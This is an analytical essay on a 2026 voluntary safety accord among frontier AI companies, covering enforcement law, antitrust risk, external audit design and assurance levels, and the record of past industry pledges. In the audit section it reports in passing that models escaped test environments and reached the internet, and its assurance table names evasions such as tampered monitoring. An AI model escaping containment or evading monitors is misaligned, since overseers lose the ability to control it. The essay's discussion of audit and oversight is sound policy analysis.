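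The other routes look weak against SB 53 in particular. Davis Wright Tremaine doubts that the FCC has authority over AI, since the agency regulates telecommunications and AI looks more like an information service. Under the FTC's theory, its ban on deception overrides state laws that make companies alter a model's truthful outputs, but SB 53 makes companies publish documents. The International Center for Law & Economics told the FTC that it knew of no state AI law that would force a company to violate the FTC Act. The most promising challenge, which the executive order raises, is probably that forced disclosure violates the companies' freedom of speech. But Davis Wright Tremaine thinks duties to test and document are easier to defend than rules about what a model may say.

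In April 2026 the Department of Justice joined a lawsuit against Colorado's law on discrimination by algorithms, according to a newsletter by the consultancy FGS Global (2026). xAI, whose owner later signed the accord, had brought the suit.

### Government contracts

The government can also make a safeguard a condition of its purchases. If a contract required the supplier to have an independent auditor and it had none, the agency could withhold payment or end the contract, and the government could bar the company from future work. This would require no new statute, and the administration already uses its buying power to influence AI models. A 2025 order told agencies not to buy models that "sacrifice truthfulness and accuracy to ideological agendas", as quoted by the law firm Morrison Foerster. The same approach would work for audits, arguably better, because an agency can more easily establish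 whether a company has an auditor than whether its model is ideologically biased.

Lying about such a condition would be more expensive than breaching it. Under the False Claims Act, a supplier that knowingly makes a false claim for government money owes three times the government's loss plus a penalty for each claim. Employees can file the lawsuit and keep part of what the government recovers. In 2022 the rocket engine maker Aerojet Rocketdyne paid $9 million to settle a lawsuit by its former head of cybersecurity, who said it had misrepresented its compliance with security requirements in federal contracts. An engineer who knew that an AI company's internal monitoring team did no actual monitoring would have the same incentive to report it.

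The accord is not tied to any contract, so this route is open only if an agency chooses to link the two. It would also reach only signatories that sell to the government, and it would depend on officials caring about the result. The Supreme Court held in 2016 that a false statement must have mattered to the government's decision to pay. If an agency kept paying a company it knew had no auditor, the company would have a good defence. FGS Global reports that in April the Department of Defense announced wider access to Google's AI tool for a workforce of more than three million. The risk of losing such a large customer would presumably still be enough to make Google hire an auditor.

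### Whether keeping the pledge could break antitrust law

Martin raises the opposite problem, that keeping the pledge could break antitrust law. The companies promised to meet and set standards together, and the Sherman Act forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. The Department of Justice can prosecute violations, and customers who paid too much as a result can sue for three times their loss.

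In *Buist v. Anthropic*, filed in September 2026 before the accord existed, four consumers allege that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business agreed to slow down AI development. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that they built their complaint from the companies' public statements. Amodei had written that coordinating on pace would require an antitrust waiver, and Altman had said that OpenAI wouldn't wait for one. The plaintiffs claim harm to paying subscribers, who would get less capable models for their money, according to the Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). Nothing in the accord concerns slowing down, but it gives the plaintiffs a signed document in which rivals promise to keep meeting.

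Meetings about how to audit a model are probably safe under antitrust law. Courts usually judge joint standards by weighing their benefits against the harm to competition, and a shared method for testing whether a model can help make a pathogen does little obvious harm. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of competing AI companies, have already signed an agreement to share information about threats and vulnerabilities, after working out its scope with their lawyers. The antitrust lawyer Evan Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests.

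The antitrust risk rises if the companies agree to hold back products, even for good reasons. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding on the grounds that price competition led to dangerous buildings. The Court rejected the argument that competition itself was dangerous. An agreement not to release models until they pass an audit might face the same objection, although the companies could reply that they still compete on everything except safety.

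Punishing a member that broke the rules would be even riskier. In 1941 the Supreme Court ruled against a guild of dress designers that boycotted shops selling copied designs and fined its own members for dealing with those shops. Trump said the signatories would be "policing each other", but if five of them refused to do business with the sixth because it had no auditor, the sixth could sue. Antitrust law therefore discourages one of the few ways the companies could enforce the accord among themselves.

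Trump's signature doesn't remove these risks. A president can't suspend the Sherman Act, and in 1940 the Supreme Court rejected a similar defence from oil companies that had propped up petrol prices. The Court said the companies would have gained no immunity even if federal officials had known about the scheme and "winked at" it. Congress has created narrow exceptions, such as those for some voluntary agreements under the Defense Production Act, but these require government supervision that the accord lacks. At most, Trump's signature might make federal prosecutors less likely to bring a case, but it doesn't deter state attorneys general or the plaintiffs in *Buist*.

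Even the signal to prosecutors turned out to be weak. AI companies asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown. The administration called the request "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to keep competitors out, according to the headline of Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Hanley and Rao (2026), who oppose an exemption, call the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. A company lawyer who read the Law360 headline would probably still allow the standards meetings, but would have a lawyer attend and keep release dates off the agenda.

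## What an external audit would have to be

Most of these laws help only once somebody knows that a company's controls are missing or don't work. Under the accord, the external auditor is responsible for finding that out. The companies have since agreed to hire auditors by 31 December, but the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. As of 6 December, none of the six companies appears to have publicly named its auditor.

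Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warns that two developers could both meet the commitment with assessments of vastly different rigour, because the accord doesn't define who qualifies as an assessor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai's firm sells AI assurance and would gain from stricter rules, but her reading of the text is correct.

### Audits, evaluations and certificates

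In an audit, a qualified party examines a company's records, systems and activities and reports whether the company's statements are accurate or whether it meets a standard. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) start from roughly this definition and add that the auditor of a frontier developer must be an outsider with deep access to information that the company doesn't publish. Miles Brundage, the lead author, used to work on policy at OpenAI and now works at AVERI, an institute that promotes such audits. Several of his 47 co-authors belong to organisations that AI companies might hire as auditors, so they may have an interest in recommending more auditing.

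Narrower checks are often called audits too. A capability evaluation measures what a model can do, such as whether it can write working code to break into a server. In a red-team exercise, people attack a system to find ways around its safeguards. A certification is a statement that a product or company has met a published standard, and its value depends on how good the standard is and how well compliance was checked.

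Models at OpenAI and Anthropic have reached the internet from test environments. If a company says its own models can't do this, a capability evaluation would show whether they are good enough at hacking to make escape a concern. A red team would try to get a model out. An auditor might do both, but would also search the logs for earlier escapes, ask staff what they did when an alarm went off, and check that somebody had fixed the hole.

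The accord calls for an "auditor or evaluator", so a firm that only tests models could arguably fill the role. Such a firm would have trouble telling whether the internal monitoring team does its job.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

The accord leaves each company to find its own auditor and, presumably, to pay the bill. In 2013, Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan described an experiment that suggests how much this can matter. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution, and the auditors routinely reported readings just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For about half of the factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a common pool and had some readings rechecked. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading was within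 the limit, and their factories cut pollution. The researchers changed several things at once, so the source of the money may not explain the whole result. Still, the signatories could copy the arrangement without a new law by paying into a fund and letting an outside body assign the auditors.

Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to depend less on the companies they audit. They argue that a fee that stays the same whatever the findings isn't enough, because an auditor who hopes for more work still has a reason to be lenient. In other fields, a firm's independence comes into question when one client provides more than 10% or 15% of its fees. A firm specializing in frontier AI would struggle to stay under that limit because there are so few possible clients. Many of the people who understand the models also own shares in the companies that build them. Brundage and colleagues would bar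 lead auditors from directly holding shares in the company they audit and require the rest of the team to disclose theirs.

Desai raises a different conflict of interest. A firm that helped design a company's controls would be assessing its own work if it audited them.

### What the auditor can see

Most outside evaluators get the same access as ordinary users, according to Brundage and colleagues, who reviewed practice up to December 2025. They send prompts to a model and study its answers. That access would have been little help in the summer of 2026, when the models escaped during testing, because an auditor who saw only the released products would have had no reason to suspect anything.

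Even with better access, an auditor who assesses one system correctly can still misjudge the company. A developer may have a well-guarded public chatbot and an internal version of the same model with fewer safeguards and more permissions. Or the company may loosen a filter or let the model use a new tool a month after the auditor approves the chatbot. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to examine the whole company, including its computing hardware and how it makes decisions, and to keep checking after the first report. Some things, such as safety culture, change slowly and need a thorough review only once or twice a year. A new release or a serious incident should prompt a fresh review.

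Companies have good reason to worry about their secrets, since a thief who copied a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) could run it without safeguards. But other industries have found ways to share secrets. Before a merger, a separate team often reads the other company's confidential papers in a closed data room and stays out of business decisions. AI auditors could similarly work on the company's premises, using monitored computers. OpenMined, which develops privacy software, has tried a technical solution with Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute, though so far only on small systems. It lets the evaluator and the company keep their material hidden from each other.

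If a company still refuses access, the auditor can put that in the report. Financial auditors who can't get the records they need may decline to give an opinion, which investors tend to read as a bad sign.

### Four levels of assurance

The reliability of an audit's conclusion depends on how much the auditor sees and for how long. Brundage and colleagues propose four "AI Assurance Levels" (AALs) so that readers of an audit report know what the auditor could have missed. They describe their cost estimates as very uncertain.

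| Level | Time and cost | Typical access | What it could find | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 (limited) | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Several versions of one system, plus some internal documents | Glaring gaps between policies and documents; basic failures of safeguards | Gaps between documents and practice; undisclosed systems |
| AAL-2 (moderate) | Months; $1 million or more | Some of the inner workings of key systems, samples of logs, past incidents, staff interviews | Sloppy practice; policies that staff don't follow; cherry-picked test results | Problems outside the sample; long-running concealment |
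| AAL-3 (high) | Several years; several million dollars a year | All models, training data and internal messages about safety | Most concealment; major undisclosed training runs | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampered monitoring |
| AAL-4 (very high) | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident records and short-notice inspections as well | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Completely new ways of evading the checks |

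The paper recommends AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. It described AAL-1 as achievable in January 2026 and projected that AAL-2 would be achievable by the middle of the year if companies and auditors invested in it. The two highest levels still need research, and AAL-4 is meant for tasks as demanding as verifying an agreement between the United States and China.

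For the accord, the step from AAL-1 to AAL-2 matters most, although a signatory can keep its word with an audit at either level. An AAL-1 auditor, who takes the company's statements largely at face value, would probably have missed the warning signs that California alleges were overlooked at OpenAI. An AAL-2 auditor, who reads incident records and interviews staff, would have had a fair chance of noticing them if the sample included the right team.

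The price shouldn't prevent an audit, since even several million dollars a year is very little for Google or Meta. Letting outsiders read the logs is probably a bigger obstacle.

These levels are a proposal, based largely on experience in other industries, and nobody seems to have measured how many faults an AI audit at each level finds. The paper also deals mainly with models whose weights stay secret. Nvidia publishes the weights of many of its models, so only part of the scheme would apply to them.

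### What the auditor checks against, and what happens next

Accountants ask whether a control would do its job if it worked as planned, and whether it does work as planned. The accord's phrase "operating as intended" covers only the second question, but an audit contract could easily include both.

An auditor needs criteria for what is good enough, but as Brundage and colleagues acknowledge, there are no generally accepted and sufficiently detailed criteria for frontier AI. The AI Evaluator Forum's standard, AEF-1, covers how evaluators should work, for instance that they should disclose conflicts of interest and choose their own methods, but not how safe a model has to be. For now, the most useful standard to audit against may be the safety framework that California already requires large developers to publish. If an auditor found that a company wasn't following its framework, the state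 could seek a penalty, as long as it learned of the finding.

Under the accord, the audit's findings go to a committee of the company's own board, so people outside the company might not hear them. Brundage and colleagues propose giving the full report to the board and executives, and in some cases to a regulator, and publishing a shorter version that states the scope, the level of assurance and anything the auditor left out. Without that information, a customer could easily mistake a clean report on one chatbot for approval of the whole company.

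A bad finding doesn't have to stop anything either. The committee has to see that the company responds, but the response could be a memo. Desai also lets the developer decide whether a serious flaw calls for more testing, a repair or limits on release. Still, developers have fixed problems that government institutes in Britain and the United States found when testing models before release. Developers will usually fix a flaw if the repair is quick, but it is less clear what a company would do if the repair meant releasing its model three months after a rival's.

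### The comparison with financial auditing

The accord provides none of the things that back a financial audit of a listed company: a legal duty, common standards, a board that oversees the auditors, and liability for bad work.

A listed American company has to publish accounts that an independent auditor has checked. If the auditor concludes that the accounts are materially wrong, the SEC won't accept them, which can keep the company from raising money from the public. A company that dismisses its auditor must announce the dismissal and disclose any recent disagreements over the accounts. A signatory that disliked its safety auditor's findings could end the contract, and the accord wouldn't require it to tell anyone.

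Listed companies also follow common accounting rules, so that investors can compare Nvidia's profits with Meta's. Their auditors follow further rules on how much evidence to gather. By contrast, if two AI companies received clean safety audits in January, nobody could tell from the results which company was safer, or whether the auditors had looked at the same things.

Until 2002, American accountants largely supervised themselves. In 2000, Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and $27 million for consulting and other work for it. Enron collapsed the next year in an accounting scandal. Congress then created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which sets standards for auditors of listed companies, inspects their work and can fine or ban them. The same law put independent directors in charge of hiring the auditor and banned auditors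 from selling many kinds of consulting to the companies they audit. The accord also has a committee of independent directors but doesn't put them in charge of choosing the auditor. Brundage and colleagues propose a non-profit "auditor of auditors" for AI, modelled on the PCAOB, with standards that the government would approve.

Investors who lose money can sometimes sue a financial auditor for careless work or fraud. A hospital harmed by a faulty AI system would find it much harder to sue the developer's auditor, particularly if it had never seen the audit report. General law offers some protection against false assurances. TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy practices, agreed in 2014 to pay $200,000 after the FTC alleged that it had skipped more than 1,000 of the yearly reviews it had promised. But the FTC could act because TRUSTe had made public claims, and an AI auditor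 who reports only to a board committee makes no public claims.

Financial auditors miss large frauds even with all these supports. EY approved the accounts of Wirecard, a German payments company, for years before Wirecard admitted in 2020 that €1.9 billion probably didn't exist. An AI audit without any of these supports would presumably miss more.

### Who could do the work

Britain's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), have perhaps the most relevant experience in government. Government testers can also use classified information, which helps them judge whether a model could assist with a biological weapon. But the two bodies have mostly tested models and done much less to check how companies run themselves. Brundage and colleagues doubt that governments can hire enough experts or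 keep up with the technology, and prefer private auditors under public supervision.

Another problem is that CAISSI's staff were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, even though CAISSI is an independent division of the Commerce Department, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). The president, who has compared the accord to a constitution, might not welcome a finding that a signatory had ignored it.

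Outside the companies, non-profit evaluators probably know the models best. METR, which measures what AI agents can do, has reviewed Anthropic's own report on the risk that its models might commit sabotage. Brundage and colleagues count this review among the first AAL-1 audits, though three of them work at METR. Groups like this are small, and they depend on the companies' goodwill for access and sometimes for money. If METR published a damning report on a company, it might lose access to that company's next model.

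Accounting firms have far more staff and long experience of checking internal controls, but they know less about how models behave. They are interested in the accord, and EY's assurance business has already published advice on it for company directors, *What boards need to know about the White House Accord* (Smith, Link and colleagues, 2026). EY has long audited the accounts of Alphabet and Meta, so it would know either company well. But a safety contract would make it more dependent on them, and it couldn't credibly judge controls it had helped to set up.

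The AICPA, the American accountants' professional body, has started to combine the two kinds of expertise. With the startup AIUC, it offers a package that includes an ordinary examination of a company's security controls and quarterly technical tests of its AI agents. Desai considers this promising. But the package seems designed for companies that sell AI agents to businesses, and a frontier laboratory would also need someone to examine its unreleased models.

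A large firm could instead lead the audit and hire METR or a similar group for the technical part, as Brundage and colleagues also suggest. The firm would take responsibility for the whole report. This looks like the most realistic way to get a serious audit in 2027, because no single candidate has all the necessary staff, expertise and independence.

Companies could also choose the cheapest auditor. *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026), a commentary by a working auditor, argues for rules partly because they would protect careful auditors from rivals who undercut them by doing the work badly. The argument is self-interested, but some evidence supports it. The economist Benjamin Edelman found that websites with TRUSTe's certificate were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as those without one. Dubious sites had the most to gain from a certificate, and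 TRUSTe's was easy enough to get.

### Whether companies should set the scope

Even an excellent auditor can report only on what the contract covers. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, objects that the accord lets companies define "the scope and scale of their own oversight", in the words of the Brookings Institution's summary of *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* (Wheeler, 2026). In *The empty national AI policy framework*, about an earlier Trump policy on AI, he wrote more broadly that "power does not regulate itself" and that the question was whether those who hold the power or democratic institutions would write the rules.

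His objection is strong, because a company could hire a first-rate auditor with no conflicts of interest and ask it to examine only the public chatbot's defences against hackers. The report would be honest and thorough, but readers would learn nothing about the test environments that models escaped from in the summer.

Supporters of the accord can reply that it is too early to fix the scope, because nobody yet knows what a good AI audit looks like, and detailed rules written in 2026 might oblige auditors to keep running tests that new models have made pointless. They can add that if companies and auditors try different approaches first, a later law can adopt the ones that worked. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute, regards the accord as in many ways a positive step towards a standard for self-regulation,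 though one that leaves questions open.

The history of accounting gives this argument some support. Accountants wrote their own auditing standards for decades, and when the PCAOB took over in 2003, it began by adopting most of them. But it took the Enron scandal to bring about public oversight, and a comparable failure in AI could hurt many people besides shareholders.

The reply also treats freedom over methods and freedom over scope as the same thing. Brundage and colleagues share the worry about locking in immature practices, but they would let the auditor choose the methods and widen the inquiry when something looks wrong. The accord leaves both decisions to the company. An auditor who could make those decisions could experiment just as much, and Wheeler would have less to object to.

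There is still the question of who writes the standards. At a G7 meeting a few months before the accord, AI executives offered to develop common standards with the governments. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) recommended accepting, on condition that governments and civil society took part and that the results were enforceable. The accord's signatories have promised to meet regularly about standards, without committing to invite anyone else.

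## Whether companies keep pledges that carry no penalty

An auditor may find a serious fault in a model, but the company decides whether to delay the release to repair the model. Connor Martin, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, criticises the accord's wording but thinks the bigger problem is that the document doesn't change what the companies stand to gain or lose.

### Martin's argument about incentives

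Martin separates two questions that people often confuse: whether the leading companies should slow the training of their best models to give themselves time to improve safety, and whether they will. An executive can sincerely believe the companies should slow down and still keep training at the same pace.

His argument starts with the limits on a laboratory's money, staff and computing power. Companies have grown by using these resources to make their best models better at the tasks customers want done, but safety work needs them too. Engineers have to clean up data, test models, train them to behave as instructed and make their reasoning easier to follow. This work is hard and expensive, and an engineer who spends a month on it can't spend that month on the next product.

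Martin then assumes that companies treat this choice as a business decision, so they will move a dollar from capability to safety only if it earns at least as much there. Since safety work pays off largely by preventing losses, companies will shift resources only when failures cost them more than advancing capabilities faster earns.

He argues that the accord does nothing to bring that about. A company whose model breaks into a hospital's network pays no new fine, and a company that delays a release still loses customers to rivals that don't. If he is right, the signing did not change which course was most profitable.

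The companies' finances make delay harder still. According to Reuters' account of Anthropic's leaked filing, which Martin cites, the company's revenue grew by more than 1,000% in 2025 to $4.6 billion, but it made an operating loss of $8 billion, spending about $2.70 for every dollar it earned. It also has to pay for huge infrastructure commitments even if its next model is late. OpenAI also expects to spend far more cash than it takes in. Companies in this position depend on investors who expect fast growth.

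Each step of the argument needs some qualification. Safety and capability compete for staff, but customers will pay for some kinds of safety. A business wants an AI agent that follows instructions and doesn't delete the wrong files. It benefits much less from testing whether the model could help a stranger make a pathogen, so the market probably supplies too little of that kind of work. Executives don't think only about money, although those who ignore it for long tend to lose their investors or their jobs. The accord also makes failure slightly more damaging, because a scandal looks worse when the company has publicly promised to prevent it.

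Most of the accord's commitments, including audits, cost companies little. Martin's argument suggests that the signatories will keep the inexpensive commitments that outsiders can see and neglect expensive ones that are hidden from view, so it gives no reason to expect them to refuse to hire auditors.

### What defenders of self-regulation say

Londono, in his commentary for the Cato Institute, is more hopeful about self-regulation and calls the accord "an innovative solution".

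A supporter of that view could reasonably reply to Martin, who treats what a company loses by delaying as fixed, that much of the loss comes from rivals getting ahead. If all six signatories take the same precautions, none falls behind the other five, so each loses less by being cautious, even though nobody pays a fine. A pact could in principle change the companies' incentives just by getting them to act together.

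But each company would have to believe that the others were keeping their word. OpenAI can't see into Google's test environments, so the commercially safe assumption is that Google is cutting corners. Microsoft and Amazon stayed outside the accord, as did every Chinese developer. And if the companies tried to solve the problem by agreeing on release dates, they would run into antitrust law.

The Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) concludes that the accord will need binding enforcement or federal oversight. Vinh Nguyen, a former chief AI officer of the National Security Agency, argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success* that self-regulation can be effective, but that safety and public trust require the government to take part. Steele (2026) accepts a narrow role for industry bodies but argues from the history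 of finance, in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader...*, that they can't replace public oversight.

These views are closer than the titles suggest, since even Londono doesn't present the accord as complete. The Atlantic Council's "or" matters, though, because enforcement raises the penalty for getting caught, while oversight raises the chance of getting caught. A simple calculation shows how much each can deter violations.

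### An example with invented figures

Imagine that a company can release a model three months early by skipping a safety check it has promised. Call its gain G. Outsiders discover the breach with probability p. If they do, the company pays a fine F and suffers a reputational loss R, as customers leave, staff resign and the share price falls. A company that cares only about money keeps its promise if the expected cost of breaking it is higher than the gain:

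p(F + R) > G

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose a company gains $500 million by breaking a pledge (G), and outsiders discover one breach in five (p = 0.2). The accord has no fines, so F is zero. The White House has now set deadlines for the four layers, but it is unknown what would happen to a company that missed one, according to LaCasse in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*. Deterrence therefore depends entirely on the reputational loss (R), which must exceed $500 million divided by 0.2, or $2.5 billion.

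If an audit raises p to 0.8, R need only exceed $625 million. The government would have to add a fine of almost $1.9 billion to deter the same company without the audit. A fine of $1 million, the most California can seek for one violation of its frontier AI law, would make hardly any difference in either case.

The audit has this effect only if the result gets beyond the board committee that receives it. Otherwise p stays close to its current value, which is probably low, since *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) notes that outsiders often can't tell whether companies follow their published safety policies.

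R is harder to estimate, and nobody seems to have measured it for an AI company. It surely depends on what happens after the breach. A skipped test could ruin the company if a fatal accident follows, but the public may barely notice it if no one is hurt. An executive who thinks an accident is unlikely will therefore estimate R to be quite low.

A company also gains less by skipping its checks if its rivals wait for theirs. With G at $100 million and no audit, R need only exceed $500 million. This calculation illustrates the supporters' reply to Martin, and it shows why companies have a reason to want one another audited.

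### The 2023 White House commitments

Five of the six signatories have made similar promises to a president before. In 2023, the Biden administration obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, and Apple joined in 2024. Nobody was responsible for checking whether the companies kept these commitments, which included having people attack their models to find weaknesses, protecting unreleased model weights and publishing reports on what their models could do.

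In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no items, using the commitments' own words, and looked for evidence on each in what the 16 companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every company independently. They agreed about three-quarters of the time and resolved their disagreements with their co-authors.

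The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77%, Meta with 67% and Nvidia with 50%. Apple scored lowest, with 13%. The five companies that later signed the accord averaged 71%, a better record than the industry as a whole. SpaceX's AI business wasn't part of the 2023 scheme.

The companies did best on marking sound and images as AI-generated, with an average of 92%. Half of them had no models that produce either and got the points automatically, but the other half averaged 84%. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where 11 of them scored zero. The paper gives the average for this commitment as both 17% and 22.9%. Only the lower figure can be right, because no company got full marks and the five with any points could not have raised the average above 21%.

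This seems to fit Martin's argument, but the pattern is partly a result of the method. All 16 companies reported their models' capabilities, which also helps to advertise them, while only Anthropic showed that it had a programme for catching insiders who might steal its weights. Wang and colleagues counted only what companies had disclosed. Most of the commitments didn't require disclosure, and a company with excellent security may have good reason to keep quiet about it.

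The companies' promise to reward outsiders who report flaws in their AI systems is a better test. Such rewards work only if people know about them, so secrecy can't explain the low scores. Eight companies scored zero, and the average was 34%. These programs cost little by the companies' standards, so expense doesn't fully explain the scores either. Perhaps nobody at the companies was responsible for keeping the promise, and nobody outside asked about it.

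In 2023 the companies committed to "empowering trust and safety teams", and the accord similarly says that each company should "empower an internal team". Wang and colleagues gave a point to any company that named such a team and showed that it had adequate resources or real authority. Only Google and Inflection earned the point, even though OpenAI ranked first overall.

The study can't show how much the companies did because of the pledge, since some would have tested their models anyway. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments state what would count as fulfilling them and have companies report, perhaps after six months, on what they changed. The accord includes no such definition or reporting requirement. The 2023 companies also promised to keep their commitments only until regulation on the same issues came into force, and they had reason to think it might. Companies may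 behave better when they expect a law, because a good record helps them argue for mild rules. The accord's signatories made their promises to a president who opposes federal legislation.

A case from 2025, after the scoring ended, suggests that a company can break a pledge with little consequence. Google released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model without a model card, the document that describes a model's abilities, limits and safety tests. It had committed to reporting publicly on its models, as *Towards Enforceable Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* points out. Google published a card some weeks later, and that summer 60 British politicians signed an open letter accusing the company of breaking its promises. In the example's terms, p was close to 1, since anyone could see that the card was missing, but F was zero and R seems to have been small.

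### The Seoul commitments

The promise AI companies made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 was much better drafted than the accord. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) lists what the companies "will" do. Each had to publish a safety framework stating which risks it would consider intolerable and what it would do if a model came close to them. The companies also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" in extreme cases, as *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) quotes the text. The deadline was the Paris summit of 10 February 2025, according to the ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025). Sixteen companies signed at first and four more later, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

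Just after the deadline, The Midas Project (2025), a group that monitors AI companies, reported that most of the original signatories, including Meta and xAI, had missed at least part of the promise. By November 2025, 12 of the 20 had published a framework. Of the other eight, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six with nothing at all, plus IBM, which had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung, whose framework covers AI that runs on its devices.

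All six companies that later signed the accord, counting xAI as SpaceX, are among the 12. So a clear promise with a deadline and a publicly visible result did get them to act, though sometimes late. This is mildly encouraging for the audits, because outsiders can see whether a company has an auditor much as they can see whether it has published a framework.

The contents of the frameworks are less encouraging. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded them on 65 criteria drawn largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. The researchers concede that low scores may be natural in a young field. But a company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so the companies could have promised much more. Many frameworks say that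 the company "may consider" drastic steps such as pausing development, which makes it almost impossible to show that a company has broken its promise.

Several of the criteria match layers of the accord. The table shows the scores for two of them beside the scores for the 2023 commitments. The framework scores for Google are for its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, and those for SpaceX are for xAI.

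| Signatory | 2023 commitments (Wang and colleagues) | Internal audit in the framework (Stelling and colleagues) | Board oversight in the framework (Stelling and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 25% | 25% |
| Google | 77% | 10% | 10% or less |
| Meta | 67% | 0% | 10% or less |
| Nvidia | 50% | 0% | 10% or less |
| OpenAI | 83% | 0% | 90% |
| SpaceX | Did not sign | 10% | 10% or less |

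On outside audits, Anthropic scored 75%. It had promised a third-party review about once a year, but only of whether it followed its own procedures, so the reviewer wouldn't have to judge whether the safeguards worked. OpenAI scored 50%, and Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI scored 10% each. The scores are based on what the companies wrote, and the companies' actual practice may be better or worse.

The accord's effect can be judged against what companies were already doing. OpenAI's board already had a safety committee that could overrule management, so the company can satisfy the fourth layer without changing anything. If Meta sets up such a committee and hires a serious outside auditor, the accord will probably deserve some of the credit.

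A company can also avoid breaking a pledge by rewriting it to require less. In its February 2025 framework, xAI committed to having outsiders test its safeguards. Stelling and colleagues found that in the August version, xAI said only that it "may" give vetted outsiders fuller versions of its publications.

Anthropic made a more important change by dropping its promise to pause unilaterally. Since 2023 it had promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. It replaced that policy on 24 February 2026 with one that left out the unilateral promise, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes. Anthropic (2026) presented the new version as a way to keep what had worked and make its decisions more transparent. But one executive told *TIME* more bluntly that unilateral commitments made little sense "if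 competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

This is strong evidence for Martin's view that companies won't accept delay while rivals race. Anthropic had the best-rated framework of the 12, and it still dropped the clause that could have hurt it the most. The change also fits badly with the Seoul promise not to build a model whose risks a company can't control. But each company sets its own thresholds for that promise, so it can argue it has never reached them.

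To its credit, the company made the change openly, so anyone could compare the old policy with the new one. Under the accord, a signatory could quietly weaken its internal controls without leaving any text to compare.

The companies have signed more pledges since the accord. On 9 November 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI joined six governments in the Paris Call, whose signatories commit to meeting rigorous safety standards with independent outside evaluation, according to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026). In early December Anthropic, Google, Nvidia and OpenAI signed the Dumfries House Principles, ten principles for human-centred AI that grew out of a meeting with King Charles III. LaCasse reports that it is unclear how binding the principles are.

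### Chemicals and nuclear power

Other industries have been regulating themselves for much longer, with very different results.

In December 1984 a gas leak from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The American chemical industry's trade association responded in 1988 with Responsible Care, a set of codes on pollution, safety and dealing with neighbours that every member had to adopt. In the early years no outsider checked whether members complied, and the association didn't punish those that failed to.

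Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the programme in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). They could compare members with other chemical companies because American law already required plants to report their toxic emissions. Members improved more slowly than non-members. Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger (2013) later compared plants that were alike in other respects and found that those owned by members released about 16% more pollution, weighted by toxicity. Membership may have given companies a good reputation that they didn't have to earn. The association eventually required its members to get outside certification.

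The nuclear industry did better. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, the companies that ran American reactors founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Its teams, which include experienced staff from other companies, inspect and grade each plant about every two years. Joseph Rees describes in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) how INPO presented the grades to the chief executives of all the companies together, so that the head of a badly run plant had to face the others. The industry's insurer also considered the grades when setting premiums. Emergency shutdowns became much rarer over the following decade, though INPO can't be credited with all of the improvement because the government also tightened its own rules after the accident.

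In *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025) conclude that industry groups were key to improving safety in nuclear power and aviation. They take this as evidence that voluntary schemes can be useful in AI too. Whether such schemes will be useful depends on how closely AI resembles nuclear power in the ways that made the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) effective.

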